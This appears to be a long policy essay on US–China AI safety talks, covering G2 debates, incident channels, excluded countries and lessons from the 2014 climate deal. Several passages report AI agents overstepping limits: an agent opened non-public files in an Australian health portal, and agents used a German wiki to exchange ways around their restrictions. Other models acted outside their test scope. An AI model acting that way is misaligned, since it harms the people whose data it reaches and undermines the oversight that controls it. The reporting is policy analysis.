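### Keeping a pledge without depending on it

A similar calculation shows when relying on a pledge is complacent. Suppose the other side has promised to behave, so officials consider dropping a precaution. They would save 2 points if it kept the promise but lose 20 if it cheated. Let *q* be the chance that it keeps the promise. Dropping the precaution is worthwhile only if 2*q* is greater than 20(1 − *q*). This requires *q* to be above about 91 per cent, so even a partner that keeps its word nine times out of ten is not reliable enough.

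Given those numbers, American hospitals should keep repairing their software whatever China promises about its AI agents, and Chinese hospitals should do the same whatever the US promises. Beijing's push for its own chip supply follows the same reasoning, since Washington could stop the chip sales it now allows.

Before signing any pledge, it would help a government to list what it would stop doing as a result. Under a training limit, the list would be long, because the limit is meant to hold back the country's own laboratories. If the other side cheated, the country could lose its position at the frontier. Neither government should accept a strict limit until it has enough access to detect violations and has agreed on penalties that the other side believes it would impose.

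Human control of nuclear launches requires no such sacrifice. Each country is safer if its own weapons obey its leaders, even if its rival is reckless. Testing before release whether models could help someone make biological weapons also protects the country that does it, since terrorists could use a model in the country that made it. Testing takes developers time, and Cammack's objection has some force if the tests become slow without finding much. A government can respond by designing better tests and dropping useless ones, whether or not its rival does the same.

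Reporting an incident can also benefit the government that reports it, because a warning may prevent mistaken retaliation even if the other side doesn't send one next time. But officials on both sides should not take silence on the channel as evidence of safety, and should keep looking for intrusions as if the other government had promised nothing.

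## Weighing the recognition that talks give Beijing

Even if both governments kept every promise, the talks could do harm that the calculations about cheating leave out. When an American cabinet member meets a Chinese vice premier to discuss AI safety, people elsewhere may conclude that Beijing is a responsible AI power. They may also come to see its way of governing AI, including censorship and surveillance, as more respectable.

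The human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang comes closest to making this argument, in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026). She writes that American AI policy emerges from open disputes among courts, companies, journalists and campaigners, while the Chinese state decides which objections the public may hear. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, warned that a national online identity system would extend state control, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Wang concludes that a negotiation which treats Beijing's priorities as all of China's concerns "risks reinforcing the very system that suppresses those voices". In *Asia-Pacific (China)* (2026), the Human Rights Foundation, a New York campaign group, relied on her article when it urged caution about AI cooperation.

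Audrye Wong and Ryan Fedasiuk of AEI worry more about markets and technical rules. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026), they argue that Beijing improves its reputation even when its engagement is mostly for show.

None of these critics wants Washington to stop talking. Wang calls some cooperation necessary, and Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to do more in international AI forums, which are their main subject. Walker (2025) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that Beijing has long invested in institutions and ideas to gain influence abroad. But he testified 15 months before the presidents agreed to the new dialogue, so his testimony is only background to it.

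### From a meeting to another country's rules

For the talks to spread Beijing's model, four things would have to happen:

1. Beijing wants recognition as a responsible AI power.
2. The talks provide some.
3. Governments or publics in other countries notice.
4. They then adopt more of Beijing's rules or vocabulary than they otherwise would have.

There is plenty of evidence that Beijing wants recognition. On 28 September 2026, a journalist asked the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether the new dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally. Guo replied that China plays a "constructive and responsible" part and wants the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). After the May summit, a Chinese law professor wrote in the state magazine *Beijing Review* (2026) that the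 two countries should "jointly shape the governance framework for the age of AI".

China's own initiatives serve the same purpose. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and a 13-point action plan followed in 2025. Wang examined both in an earlier article, *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026). The initiative calls for respecting other countries' sovereignty and obeying their laws, which would require a foreign AI company to censor its model wherever local law demanded it. The action plan mentions privacy but not free expression or access to information.

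China has also founded a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement in July 2026, including Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Gokce (2026) reported in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, and his presence gave China a kind of recognition that did not depend on Washington.

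Beijing could want both standing and safety. In *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), MIRI, a Californian institute that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, treats similar official statements as grounds for hope. The statements are consistent with either motive, so they can't show which is stronger.

Washington has given Beijing some recognition. After the May summit, Trump told Fox News that the United States and China were "the two great countries" and called them the "G-2", according to Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership*. In November, Bessent said the two nations needed to show that they could reconcile competition with "the responsibilities of leadership", The Straits Times reported. But most of this prestige came from presidential summits that also covered trade and would probably have taken place without an AI dialogue.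 The 2024 Geneva talks are a better guide to how much recognition AI talks give Beijing by themselves. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, recalls in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese side "decided to play for geopolitical advantage", but he does not identify any advantage it gained.

There is little evidence that other countries noticed. When Trump and Xi met in November, a headline in the Brazilian magazine Veja presented Xi as asking the Americans to keep AI under human control (*O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*). A headline in India's The Daily Jagran set American claims of leadership against Xi's "AI for all" (*Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Two headlines are weak evidence of public opinion, and both articles drew much of their contrast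 from Trump's attack on "globalist regulation" rather than from the dialogue.

Opinion surveys could show more, but none of the critics cites one that measured China's standing before and after a round of talks. Researchers could also tell half of a survey's respondents about the dialogue and compare their answers with the other half's. If half the public already thinks China is a responsible AI power, an ordinary poll of 1,000 people split this way would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of about nine percentage points. To have the same chance of detecting a three-point rise, researchers would need about 4,400 people in each group. Most polls could therefore miss a small effect.

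UN votes are even less useful for 2024. The United States and China each sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI that year, and the assembly adopted both without a vote, so no country had to choose between them. Later votes on China's proposals could be more informative if researchers compared them with how the same countries usually vote on Chinese resolutions.

There is better evidence that other countries are adopting Chinese rules, but little evidence that the talks are the reason. Wong and Fedasiuk report that China has announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia and is helping translate its technical standards for Southeast Asian countries to consult. They think Chinese infrastructure is the most important way these rules spread. Chinese firms have invested in or won contracts for more than $22 billion of digital infrastructure in 106 countries since 2017. A ministry that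 buys Chinese equipment and hires Chinese advisers may find it convenient to copy Chinese rules too.

Joining a Chinese-led body also doesn't mean accepting China's political model. Kazakhstan signed the Shanghai agreement three weeks after joining Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). The same source reports that governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first in consultations before a July UN meeting on AI, while most other groups chose safety. Many governments may therefore have signed in Shanghai to get training and computing power. The Shanghai government's summary, *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), mentions no duty to copy Chinese content rules.

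Some Chinese rules would be worth copying on their merits. In ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026), one contributor describes a Hangzhou court's ruling that a company acted illegally when it dismissed a worker because AI could do much of his job, and another describes a draft law written by academics that would penalise companies for retaliating against employees who report safety concerns. Neither idea has anything to do with censorship, so critics who count every borrowed rule as a gain for authoritarianism will overstate the harm.

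### What refusing to talk would change

Most of China's gains came while the two governments were not holding AI talks. China proposed the Shanghai organisation in July 2025, 14 months after the Geneva meeting. In February 2026, Chinese models handled more than half of the world's tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) for the first time, according to a Chinese newspaper report that Wang cites. About 70 per cent of the modified models on Hugging Face are now based on a Chinese model, according to the notes to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

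This popularity spreads Chinese information controls directly. Developers in Uganda built a local-language chatbot on Alibaba's Qwen-3 model. Researchers found that the chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. The developers might have chosen an American model if one had been cheaper or better, but an American refusal to meet Chinese officials would not have changed the chatbot.

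The timing weakens the objection without disproving it. Talks could still speed up a trend that began without them, and the Shanghai organisation announced its first members two months after Trump and Xi agreed to start the new dialogue. But 29 governments usually need more than two months to negotiate an agreement, so the summit is unlikely to have been the main cause.

Refusing to talk could also help Beijing by making it look like the willing party. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for closer coordination on AI risks on the same day that Trump denounced international regulation. The contrast would have been sharper if Washington had also been boycotting the talks. Yet the two headlines in Brazil and India appeared even though Washington was taking part, which suggests that attending gives limited protection if the president attacks the idea of rules.

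Supporters of narrow talks reply that discussing a technical danger doesn't endorse the other side's government. The United States signed arms control treaties with the Soviet Union while condemning its political system. *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which the Sinocism newsletter's author says he wrote with an AI model, argues that the two countries don't need to share a political system or a philosophy of regulation.

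That is right about the content of the talks, but Beijing can still present them as it likes. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, a commentary on the Geneva round, explains that Chinese leaders saw it as a meeting about US–China relations first and AI second. A technical agenda limits what American officials sign and gives Beijing less to celebrate on state television. An incident channel staffed by duty officers would bring it much less prestige than a joint presidential declaration on the future of AI.

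The talks would do more direct harm if American officials stopped criticising repression to protect them. *The party's AI* (2025), by the Australian think tank ASPI, describes how China uses AI in policing, courts, censorship and the surveillance of ethnic minorities. If the talks led Washington to say less about such practices, or to drop sanctions on the companies involved, people in China could be worse off even if nobody abroad changed their opinion of Beijing. Wang and the Human Rights Foundation give no example of this. Researchers could look for one by comparing official statements and sanctions from before and after May 2026.

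### Words that cover two aims

Beijing could gain more from a joint text than from a meeting if the text used words that also describe censorship. In July, Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI and for preventing "malicious use". Kimmel warns that one government may use such terms to mean protecting users, and another to mean protecting its technology industry and national security from foreign threats.

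The two meanings can appear close together in China's technical standards. TC260, the committee that wrote about AI escaping human control, also tells developers how to filter training data. Wong and Fedasiuk explain that developers must sample 4,000 items from each source and reject the source if more than 5 per cent contain "illegal and negative" information. That category includes material the Communist Party finds politically inconvenient. The 2025 edition of TC260's safety framework also lists threats to "ideological safety". If American officials welcomed the whole framework, they would be welcoming that passage too.

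Negotiators can reduce the problem by describing a specific danger or action. The wording in the last column below is illustrative.

| Shared phrase | What a safety engineer may mean | What else it could cover | Narrower wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Secure and controllable" | People can stop a system that misbehaves | China relies less on foreign technology | "The operator can shut the agent down within ten minutes" |
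| "Malicious use" | Someone uses a model to make a bioweapon | Someone uses a model to criticise the government | "Help with producing a pathogen on the agreed list" |
| "Values alignment" | A model pursues the goals its developers intended | A model repeats official positions | "The model does not hide its abilities from testers" |
| "Keeping models from non-state actors" | Terrorists can't obtain a dangerous model | Chinese companies stop publishing open-weight models | "Developers test for bioweapons help before publishing a model" |

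The American phrase in the last row could hide an aim Beijing would reject. Bessent used similar words on the sidelines of the May summit, and Chinese officials could reasonably ask what he meant.

Chinese experts have already written some of the narrower wording, in the passages on self-improvement and escape from tests in TC260's 2026 framework. The analyst Poe Zhao points out in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that the framework is only guidance. Still, negotiators could borrow those passages without endorsing the rest of it.

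Precise wording takes longer to negotiate, and it may exclude a danger that nobody has thought of yet. It also doesn't address Wang's complaint that the Chinese people most affected by AI have no voice in the talks. American officials could partly make up for that by consulting Chinese researchers and activists abroad, and by describing Beijing's positions as the government's rather than as China's.

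### The same charge against Washington

Chinese critics can raise the same objection about Washington. In July, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others", The Korea Times reported. If China joined a statement that treated access to advanced chips as a safety problem, Washington could cite the statement to defend its export controls.

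The September agenda gave some grounds for this fear. Imran Khalid writes in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026) that the agenda included cyberattacks, which endanger both countries, but also American complaints about distillation. A White House official had accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, which came out 15 days after Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5. Khalid notes that the administration has published no proof. If a joint text listed distillation among AI's dangers, Beijing would appear to have accepted the complaint.

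Talks can also make Washington look more responsible than it is. Trump's June 2026 executive order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, but participation is voluntary and the order rules out compulsory licensing. In the same month, the National Security Agency was preparing Anthropic's Mythos for offensive cyber operations, according to a TechCrunch report that Khalid cites. American AI is not unregulated, since officials have delayed some releases in practice, but a foreign government has little published law by which to judge those officials' decisions.

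The evidence has the same gaps as before. Khalid describes how the American record looks from outside, but he has no survey showing that the talks have improved that view. Kimmel concedes that either government may want to look like a "responsible power" by talking, without taking any action.

Other countries can test both claims by asking about military AI. At a summit in Spain early in 2026, China and the United States both declined to join a declaration on responsible military use of AI. In November, Bessent announced that their presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The declaration's signatories could ask both countries which of its commitments they now accept.

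## Dealing with the countries left out

Other governments can put questions to Washington and Beijing, but they are not part of the AI dialogue. Their complaint about being excluded predates the talks. Politicians and scholars have argued for about twenty years over whether the United States and China should form a G2, and the talks have revived that argument.

### From Bergsten's proposal to the 2026 summits

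In a 2004 paper listed in the Munk School's *The Troubled Reality of the World's Biggest Relationship*, the American economist C. Fred Bergsten wrote about a "G-2" of the United States and Europe. He soon applied the term to the United States and China, and in a 2008 *Foreign Affairs* article he urged Washington to make Beijing its "main partner in managing the world economy". He also thought it would be "impolitic" for either government to say "G-2" in public, according to a critique from the Rising Powers Initiative, whose author found the premise astounding.

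Zbigniew Brzezinski, formerly President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, took the idea to Beijing in January 2009 and extended it well beyond economics, to climate change, peacekeeping and the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. Brookings' *The United States and China* (2011) summarises the argument in both proposals, which was that only these two countries could supply the public goods the world needed, meaning benefits such as financial stability that every country enjoys whoever provides them. People who make the duopoly argument for AI talks claim something similar about safety.

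China's premier, Wen Jiabao, turned the idea down when President Obama visited Beijing that November. According to Xinhua's *Wen* (2009), he told Obama that China was still a developing country, that it would not align itself with any country or bloc, and that all nations, not just one or two, should decide global issues. He also told Obama that US–China cooperation could play a "unique role" in building a new international order, and asked him to relax restrictions on high-technology exports. Xi's government combines much the same positions today.

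President Trump revived the term "G2" on 30 October 2025, when he announced online that the G2 would be "convening shortly", just before he met Xi in Busan, South Korea. The two met three more times in 2026. The Straits Times credits the May and September meetings with agreements that included a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods. In Shenzhen in November, Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, the first time he had done so for a foreign leader since taking power in 2012. They also held a three-way meeting with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin.

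The ceremony suggested a partnership of equals, but most of the agreements concern trade between the two countries, which falls far short of the joint leadership of the world economy that Bergsten had in mind.

### Why Beijing wants the rank without the name

Chinese officials have kept rejecting the "G2" label. At a press conference on 8 March 2026, a reporter asked Foreign Minister Wang Yi about sharing responsibility for the world with Washington. Wang agreed that the two countries had great influence but said "there are more than 190 countries on our planet", according to Business Standard's *China spurns G2 global co-governance, says world needs collective efforts*. He also warned against bypassing the United Nations, as CNA's *China rejects ‘major power co-governance’, warns against bypassing UN* reported. After Trump used the term again in May, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador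 to Washington, said it was "impossible" for one or two countries to run the world, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Former US Envoy Says Beijing Rejects Trump’s ‘G-2’ Tag* (2026).

Yet Beijing does want to be ranked alongside the United States. *Planul „G2”*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, notes that Beijing can take Trump's phrase "G2" as recognition that China has become a comparable power, and suggests two reasons why it still won't repeat the phrase. China presents itself to developing countries as an alternative to Western influence, which would be hard to keep up while claiming a right to run the world with Washington. It is also wary of the burdens of leadership, especially in crises such as those in the Middle East.

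Suspicion of American motives probably also matters. In 2009 Shi Yinhong, of Renmin University in Beijing, called the G2 "an American strategy" for getting China to handle financial and security issues the way Washington wanted, according to Global Issues' *CHINA* (2009). At the time, the United States wanted China to let its currency rise. Today, a Chinese official could suspect that shared responsibility for AI will lead to a request to hold back Chinese developers.

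China's AI companies give Beijing a commercial reason to avoid the label too. Roytburg (2026) observed in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the September dialogue took place while Beijing was courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Beijing wants other countries to build on Chinese models and join its new AI organisation in Shanghai, so it would gain little by telling them that it and Washington will make the rules.

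Not every Chinese adviser agrees. Orange Wang (2026), in *Formal China-US G2 framework key to world peace*, reported that the political scientist Zheng Yongnian believes a de facto G2 already exists and that a formal one would help guarantee peace. Wang Yi's position remains the official one. Beijing prefers to speak of a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that describes how the two countries should treat each other and does not imply that they govern anyone else.

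### What other governments fear

Governments outside the talks have reason to worry about four things:

- Washington and Beijing may agree on rules that everyone else later has to follow.
- One of them may give up something that protects a third country in return for a promise on AI.
- They may define AI's risks by what alarms the two of them.
- They may warn each other about an incident and leave the country under attack to find out later.

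Much of the anxiety on record has little to do with AI, and ending the AI dialogue would not remove its causes. After the Busan meeting, a Politico analysis that Liberal.gr carried in Greek warned that better US–China relations could push European interests aside, for example on trade, raw materials and Ukraine. China accounted for 98 per cent of the EU's rare-earth permanent magnets, and Trump said that China's purchases of Russian oil had not been discussed.

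Of the countries left out, Taiwan has the most to fear, because the US and China could bargain over its security. Before the September summit, Lewis and colleagues called it the summit of "the 3 Ts: Taiwan, technology, and trade". The two governments' brief descriptions of the AI dialogue don't mention Taiwan, but it is reasonable to fear that leaders might include it in a bargain, since trade negotiators run the dialogue and the presidents can discuss every issue together.

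European leaders have talked a good deal about AI risk since September. At an informal meeting in Dublin on 13 November, their first in-depth discussion of AI, European Council President António Costa stressed the importance of supervision and international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). On 1 December, Hungary's technology minister told his EU colleagues that the bloc should speak with one voice and initiate an international agreement. France's digital minister wanted Europe to play an important role in shaping AI safety rules. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, citing Politico, links these remarks to new warnings from Anthropic but does not report any minister commenting on the US–China dialogue.

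The ministers' concerns show why a definition of risk written in Washington and Beijing might not suit everyone. Estonia's minister spoke of AI-enabled propaganda and autonomous weapons. Greece's minister wanted to protect children who become emotionally dependent on chatbots and to safeguard the elections that several member states will hold in 2027, according to Newsit's *Παπαστεργίου* (2026). He also proposed using European computing power to test AI safeguards without relying on companies' assurances. A dialogue about escaped AI agents and human control of weapons would leave out much of this.

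The EU can set conditions for models in its own market without a seat in the dialogue. European Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said after the December meeting that providers may not continue developing, selling or using a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable, and that the Commission would make full use of its powers, according to Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026). Europe is also trying to gain influence through investment. Xinhua reports plans for seven AI "gigafactories", with about €30 billion of investment. Smaller countries don't have as large a market or as much money to invest.

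A brief news search found no official comment on the AI dialogue from Japan, South Korea, India or Australia, but this is weak evidence of indifference, since allies often raise such worries in private. Developing countries have no single view, though their governments' priorities before the July UN meeting suggest that some care more about building their own AI capacity than about joining safety talks.

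| Worry | Example | Could changes to the AI talks reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | Europe's dependence on Chinese magnets | No |
| Ukraine | China's purchases of Russian oil | No |
| Taiwan | Taiwan and AI on one summit agenda | Partly, by keeping the subjects apart |
| Narrow definitions of risk | Estonia's concern about propaganda | Partly, by consulting others |
| Late warning | The breach in Australia | Yes, by notifying the victim |

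### What the channel would have done for Australia

Australia has already been warned late about an AI incident. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files in a government health data portal connected with Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September.

If the US–China incident channel had existed in June, it would not have directly helped Australia. The agent came from an American company and the victim was Australian, so Washington would have had no reason to tell Beijing. If agents from the United States or China could reach any of the UN's 193 members, there would be 384 possible combinations of origin country and foreign victim, and the channel would cover two of them. Incidents won't be spread evenly, because so many of the world's computers are in those two countries, but victims elsewhere are already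 on record. Khalid describes how OpenAI agents used a defunct German software wiki as a message board in the spring of 2026, posting about 18,000 times and exchanging ways around their restrictions.

The agents could come from either the US or China. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists models from Anthropic, Google and China's Moonshot that also acted outside the intended scope of their tests.

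If the agent had also entered a Chinese hospital, an American duty officer might have used the channel to warn Beijing within hours, while Australia, a US ally, waited until September for a warning.

If Washington and Beijing required a warning only after serious harm, and other countries copied that rule, the victim's government might never learn of a breach like Australia's.

Australia could have benefited indirectly if the channel had led Washington to make companies report incidents quickly. A reporting rule could have saved almost all of the twelve-week delay if OpenAI noticed the incident in the first week, but at most one week if it noticed after eleven. With an early report, Canberra could have checked much sooner what the agent had copied and whether patients needed a warning. Because Washington and Canberra are close allies with many ways to reach each other, a duty to report would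 have helped Australia more than another hotline.

A Chinese AI agent in an Australian portal would be a harder case. Australia would depend on China to tell it directly, or on the United States to pass on what China had said through the channel. A government that shares sensitive information usually expects to be asked before it is passed on, and waiting for permission could take days. The channel's rules should therefore let either side alert any third country affected by an incident without asking first.

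### Ways of consulting them, and their costs

Washington can already brief European allies through the US–EU Dialogue on China. At its seventh meeting, in September 2024, each side discussed its recent dealings with Beijing, according to EEAS's *EU-US* (2024), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service. They planned to meet again in the first half of 2025 but did not. Guancha's *美国找上欧盟* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, reports that the EU repeatedly suggested China as an area of common ground during tariff negotiations and that Washington refused. But Washington eventually asked to restart the dialogue.

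The eighth meeting took place in Brussels in the first week of December 2026, two weeks after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It was a good opportunity to brief the Europeans, but there is no public sign that the Americans discussed AI there. Shorouk News's Arabic summary of the State Department's statement lists strategic assessments of China, economic security and foreign policy, but not AI. A UA.News preview, *US and EU to resume talks on China*, lists tariffs, critical minerals and chipmaking equipment. The Americans may have described the AI dialogue in private.

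One way to make briefings more regular would be to revive the Trade and Technology Council, where American and European officials used to compare their positions on China, as the Atlantic Council's *Recommendations for coordinating US-EU policy* proposes. But briefings are only useful if the officials giving them know their own government's position. Noah Barkin, an analyst quoted by UA.News, thinks Washington is sending conflicting signals on China and that the EU now has the more coherent strategy.

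Briefings can also leak. If each of the EU's 27 governments had an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking a negotiating position, the chance of at least one leak would be about 42 per cent (1 − 0.98^27). With five governments, it would be about 10 per cent. Washington could give every partner the agenda beforehand and the results afterwards, but keep its negotiating position to itself. Beijing may still see the briefings as an attempt to organise others against it, since its foreign ministry routinely condemns "small circles" aimed at third parties. Beijing could brief its own partners in the same way, including the members of the Shanghai organisation.

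Sharing incident notices would do more for a country in Australia's position. Governments already accept similar arrangements in trade. On 26 November the EU and a group of trans-Pacific countries launched a voluntary network to warn each other about supply disruptions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU seeks closer trade ties with Trans-Pacific bloc*. In October the EU and Beijing reached an understanding that each would warn the other before adding companies to its export-control lists, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-China trade talks grapple with tariffs, rare earths, and export controls* (2026). Neither arrangement covers AI, but the second shows that governments can agree to warn each other about measures they plan to take against each other's companies.

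For AI, the government of the developer's country should warn the affected country at least as early as it warns its rival. The affected country needs details that help it find the intruder, while others may need only enough to check their own systems. Every extra recipient increases the risk of exposing a software flaw before engineers have fixed it. Victims may also publicise the notice, which could make companies more reluctant to report. The US and China can still write this duty to warn into the channel's rules. In May a senior US official said that the channel's form was "yet to be determined", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), and the September texts did not settle who would receive a warning.

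Washington and Beijing could also publish their reporting template and definitions and invite any country to adopt them. This would spread a useful practice without making the two governments wait for a global agreement, but other countries would have no say in writing the rules. Publishing a draft and asking for comments would help, though it would cause some delay and probably prompt requests to add subjects such as propaganda, on which the two governments are unlikely to agree.

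The most direct way to protect countries left out of the talks is to limit the agenda to what the US and China each control, namely their own developers, reporting rules and armed forces. This would exclude Taiwan's defences, other countries' AI laws and Dutch chipmaking machines. However, a bill in the US Congress could force ASML, which makes the machines, to stop supplying and servicing equipment in China whatever happens in the AI talks.

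A limited agenda would rule out a cap on compute, since that needs the participation of the countries that supply the chips. It would also prevent negotiators from offering concessions on other issues in exchange for a safety promise, which is a drawback if Beijing won't make one otherwise. It would not stop Trump and Xi from raising Taiwan and AI in the same conversation. Moving the dialogue out of the trade consultations would make the separation more convincing to other countries, though it might make the dialogue less durable.

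## Learning from the 2014 US–China climate announcement

Countries outside a two-power deal can benefit from it if it makes a wider agreement easier to reach. The usual example is the climate announcement that President Obama and President Xi made in Beijing on 12 November 2014. Thirteen months later, nearly 200 countries adopted the Paris Agreement. Todd Stern (2020), the chief US climate negotiator at the time, wrote that the announcement "paved the way" for the agreement, but he negotiated the announcement and so has an interest in its reputation. If he is right, a modest US–China understanding on AI might help to produce a global one.

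### What the two presidents announced

Obama and Xi did not sign a treaty. In the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), each country set out what it "intends" to do:

- The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025 and make best efforts to reach 28 per cent.
- China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, or earlier if possible, and about 20 per cent of its primary energy would come from non-fossil sources by 2030.

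According to The White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation*, the American target would roughly double the pace of emissions cuts, from 1.2 per cent a year to between 2.3 and 2.8 per cent. The faster pace would take emissions from 83 per cent of their 2005 level, the earlier target for 2020, to between 72 and 74 per cent in 2025.

China had never before agreed to a peak in its emissions. Conservative critics in the United States complained that those emissions could keep rising for 16 years while Americans made costly cuts. The 20 per cent zero-emission energy goal partly addresses this complaint, because China could not leave all the construction until the final year. The White House estimated that China would need 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of new zero-emission capacity, more than the capacity of all its coal plants at the time.

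### Nine months of private talks

In *Todd Stern* (2019), a Georgetown University podcast interview, Stern recalls that Secretary of State John Kerry asked him in January 2014 what they should do next with China. Someone on Stern's team suggested that the two countries jointly announce their targets for Paris when Obama visited Beijing that November. Stern liked the idea but doubted that China, which usually sided with developing countries, would want to appear so close to the United States.

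He called his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, in February, and Kerry then raised the idea with Xi. In a joint statement that month, the two governments said only that they would share information about their plans for after 2020 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2014). Obama wrote to Xi in March, but Xi was noncommittal when they met in The Hague later that month, American officials told The Irrawaddy.

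The journalist Jeff Goodell, in *How a deal was sealed*, describes what followed. In June, Obama's environmental regulator proposed cutting power-plant emissions by 30 per cent, which gave his negotiators evidence that he was serious. In July, Chinese officials said a deal might be possible but not until 2015. Obama sent a second letter in early September. Later that month, Vice-Premier Zhang Gaoli told Obama in New York that Xi wanted to announce the deal in Beijing.

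China disclosed its proposed targets only in the last week of October. The Americans wanted China's emissions to peak before 2030 but learned that the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership body, had already approved 2030 as the date. They then asked China to publish its internal goal for non-fossil energy. China wanted the text to preserve the distinction between the obligations of developed and developing countries. The negotiators settled both points the day before the summit began.

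Nearly all of this account comes from American officials, who naturally emphasise their own persistence. They don't fully explain why Xi changed his mind between July and September. He was about to host a summit and wanted something big to announce. Cutting coal use would also ease China's air pollution, which one study linked to 1.2 million premature deaths there in 2010.

The talks stayed secret throughout. Goodell travelled with the American delegation in July 2014 and saw no sign of a deal, though it was only four months away. Public silence about the November 2026 AI session is therefore only weak evidence that it did not take place.

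### How the announcement could have helped in Paris

The announcement's most obvious contribution was to make it harder for countries to use US or Chinese inaction as an excuse for their own. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding targets only for developed countries, and the US Senate had already warned President Clinton not to accept an agreement that left out developing countries. China replied that rich countries had caused the problem and should act first. Other countries could wait for both to act. Peggy Liu, who runs a clean-energy organisation in Shanghai, told Goodell's publisher that Australia was one of the countries using China as a reason not to act.

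The announcement undercut that excuse in both countries at once. Jairam Ramesh, a former Indian environment minister, said that Obama and Xi had broken "the logjam of climate politics". The announcement also raised the share of world emissions covered by new targets from 11 per cent to 56. China Daily's *Obama, Xi agree on climate change plan* (2014) put the European Union's share at 11 per cent, the United States' at 16 and China's at 29, and the EU had announced its target the month before.

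Obama and Xi also showed that very different countries could set different kinds of target. Stern argues that an economy growing by 9 or 10 per cent a year could not cut its total emissions without enormous disruption, but could emit less than it otherwise would have. The United States therefore promised to cut its emissions, and China promised that its emissions would peak. This approach predated their announcement. In 2013, a UN conference in Warsaw had asked all countries to prepare their own "intended nationally determined contributions", a term the White House used in its fact sheet.

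The clearest evidence of the announcement's influence is that later UN climate negotiations adopted its wording. The talks in Lima almost collapsed in December 2014 when a bloc of 134 developing countries wanted the countries classed as developed in 1992 to make commitments first. The US–China announcement had kept the old principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" and added "in light of different national circumstances", which let developing countries keep the principle without making the 1992 list permanent. King, in *Stern discipline*, quotes Stern telling reporters that he and Xie "were able to offer that language up". The added phrase went into the Lima text and then, with one small change, into the Paris Agreement.

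Obama and Xi made a similar compromise in September 2015. According to a White House fact sheet archived by The American Presidency Project, they wanted a reporting system with flexibility for "those developing countries that need it in light of their capacities". The Paris Agreement's article on transparency uses almost the same words. But Dialogue Earth's *US-China joint climate projects can help raise sights of global deal* pointed out that China could use the compromise to insist, far into the future, on weaker UN commitments than America's.

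The two countries also helped the Paris Agreement take effect quickly, as China-US Focus' *The Path to Paris* (2021) notes. It could not take effect until at least 55 countries, together producing at least 55 per cent of global emissions, had joined. On the UN's figures, the United States and China produced about 38 per cent. Without them, countries producing almost nine-tenths of the remaining emissions would have had to join. They joined together in September 2016, and the agreement came into force two months later.

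### What would probably have happened anyway

Paris would probably have produced some agreement even without the 2014 announcement. Governments had decided in Durban in 2011 to finish one by 2015, and Stern said he was in the middle of a four-year process when Climate One interviewed him for *Going to Paris*, before the announcement. The EU already had its target. The United States intended to submit its own by March 2015, and Chinese officials had said they might be ready that year. Without a joint announcement, both countries would probably have published their targets separately, several months later.

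Those months could still have mattered. Stern and Xie would have arrived in Lima without an agreed phrase, and other governments would have had less time to plan around the two largest emitters. Dialogue Earth also argues that the presidents' commitments pushed China to strengthen its plan and accept the transparency rules.

In a later interview with NewsChina, *Cooler Relations (II)*, Stern calls the announcement the most important event in pushing the Paris Agreement forward. He notes that more than 180 countries had filed targets by the time of the Paris conference. But the UN had asked all of them for targets, so the number doesn't show how many filed because of Obama and Xi.

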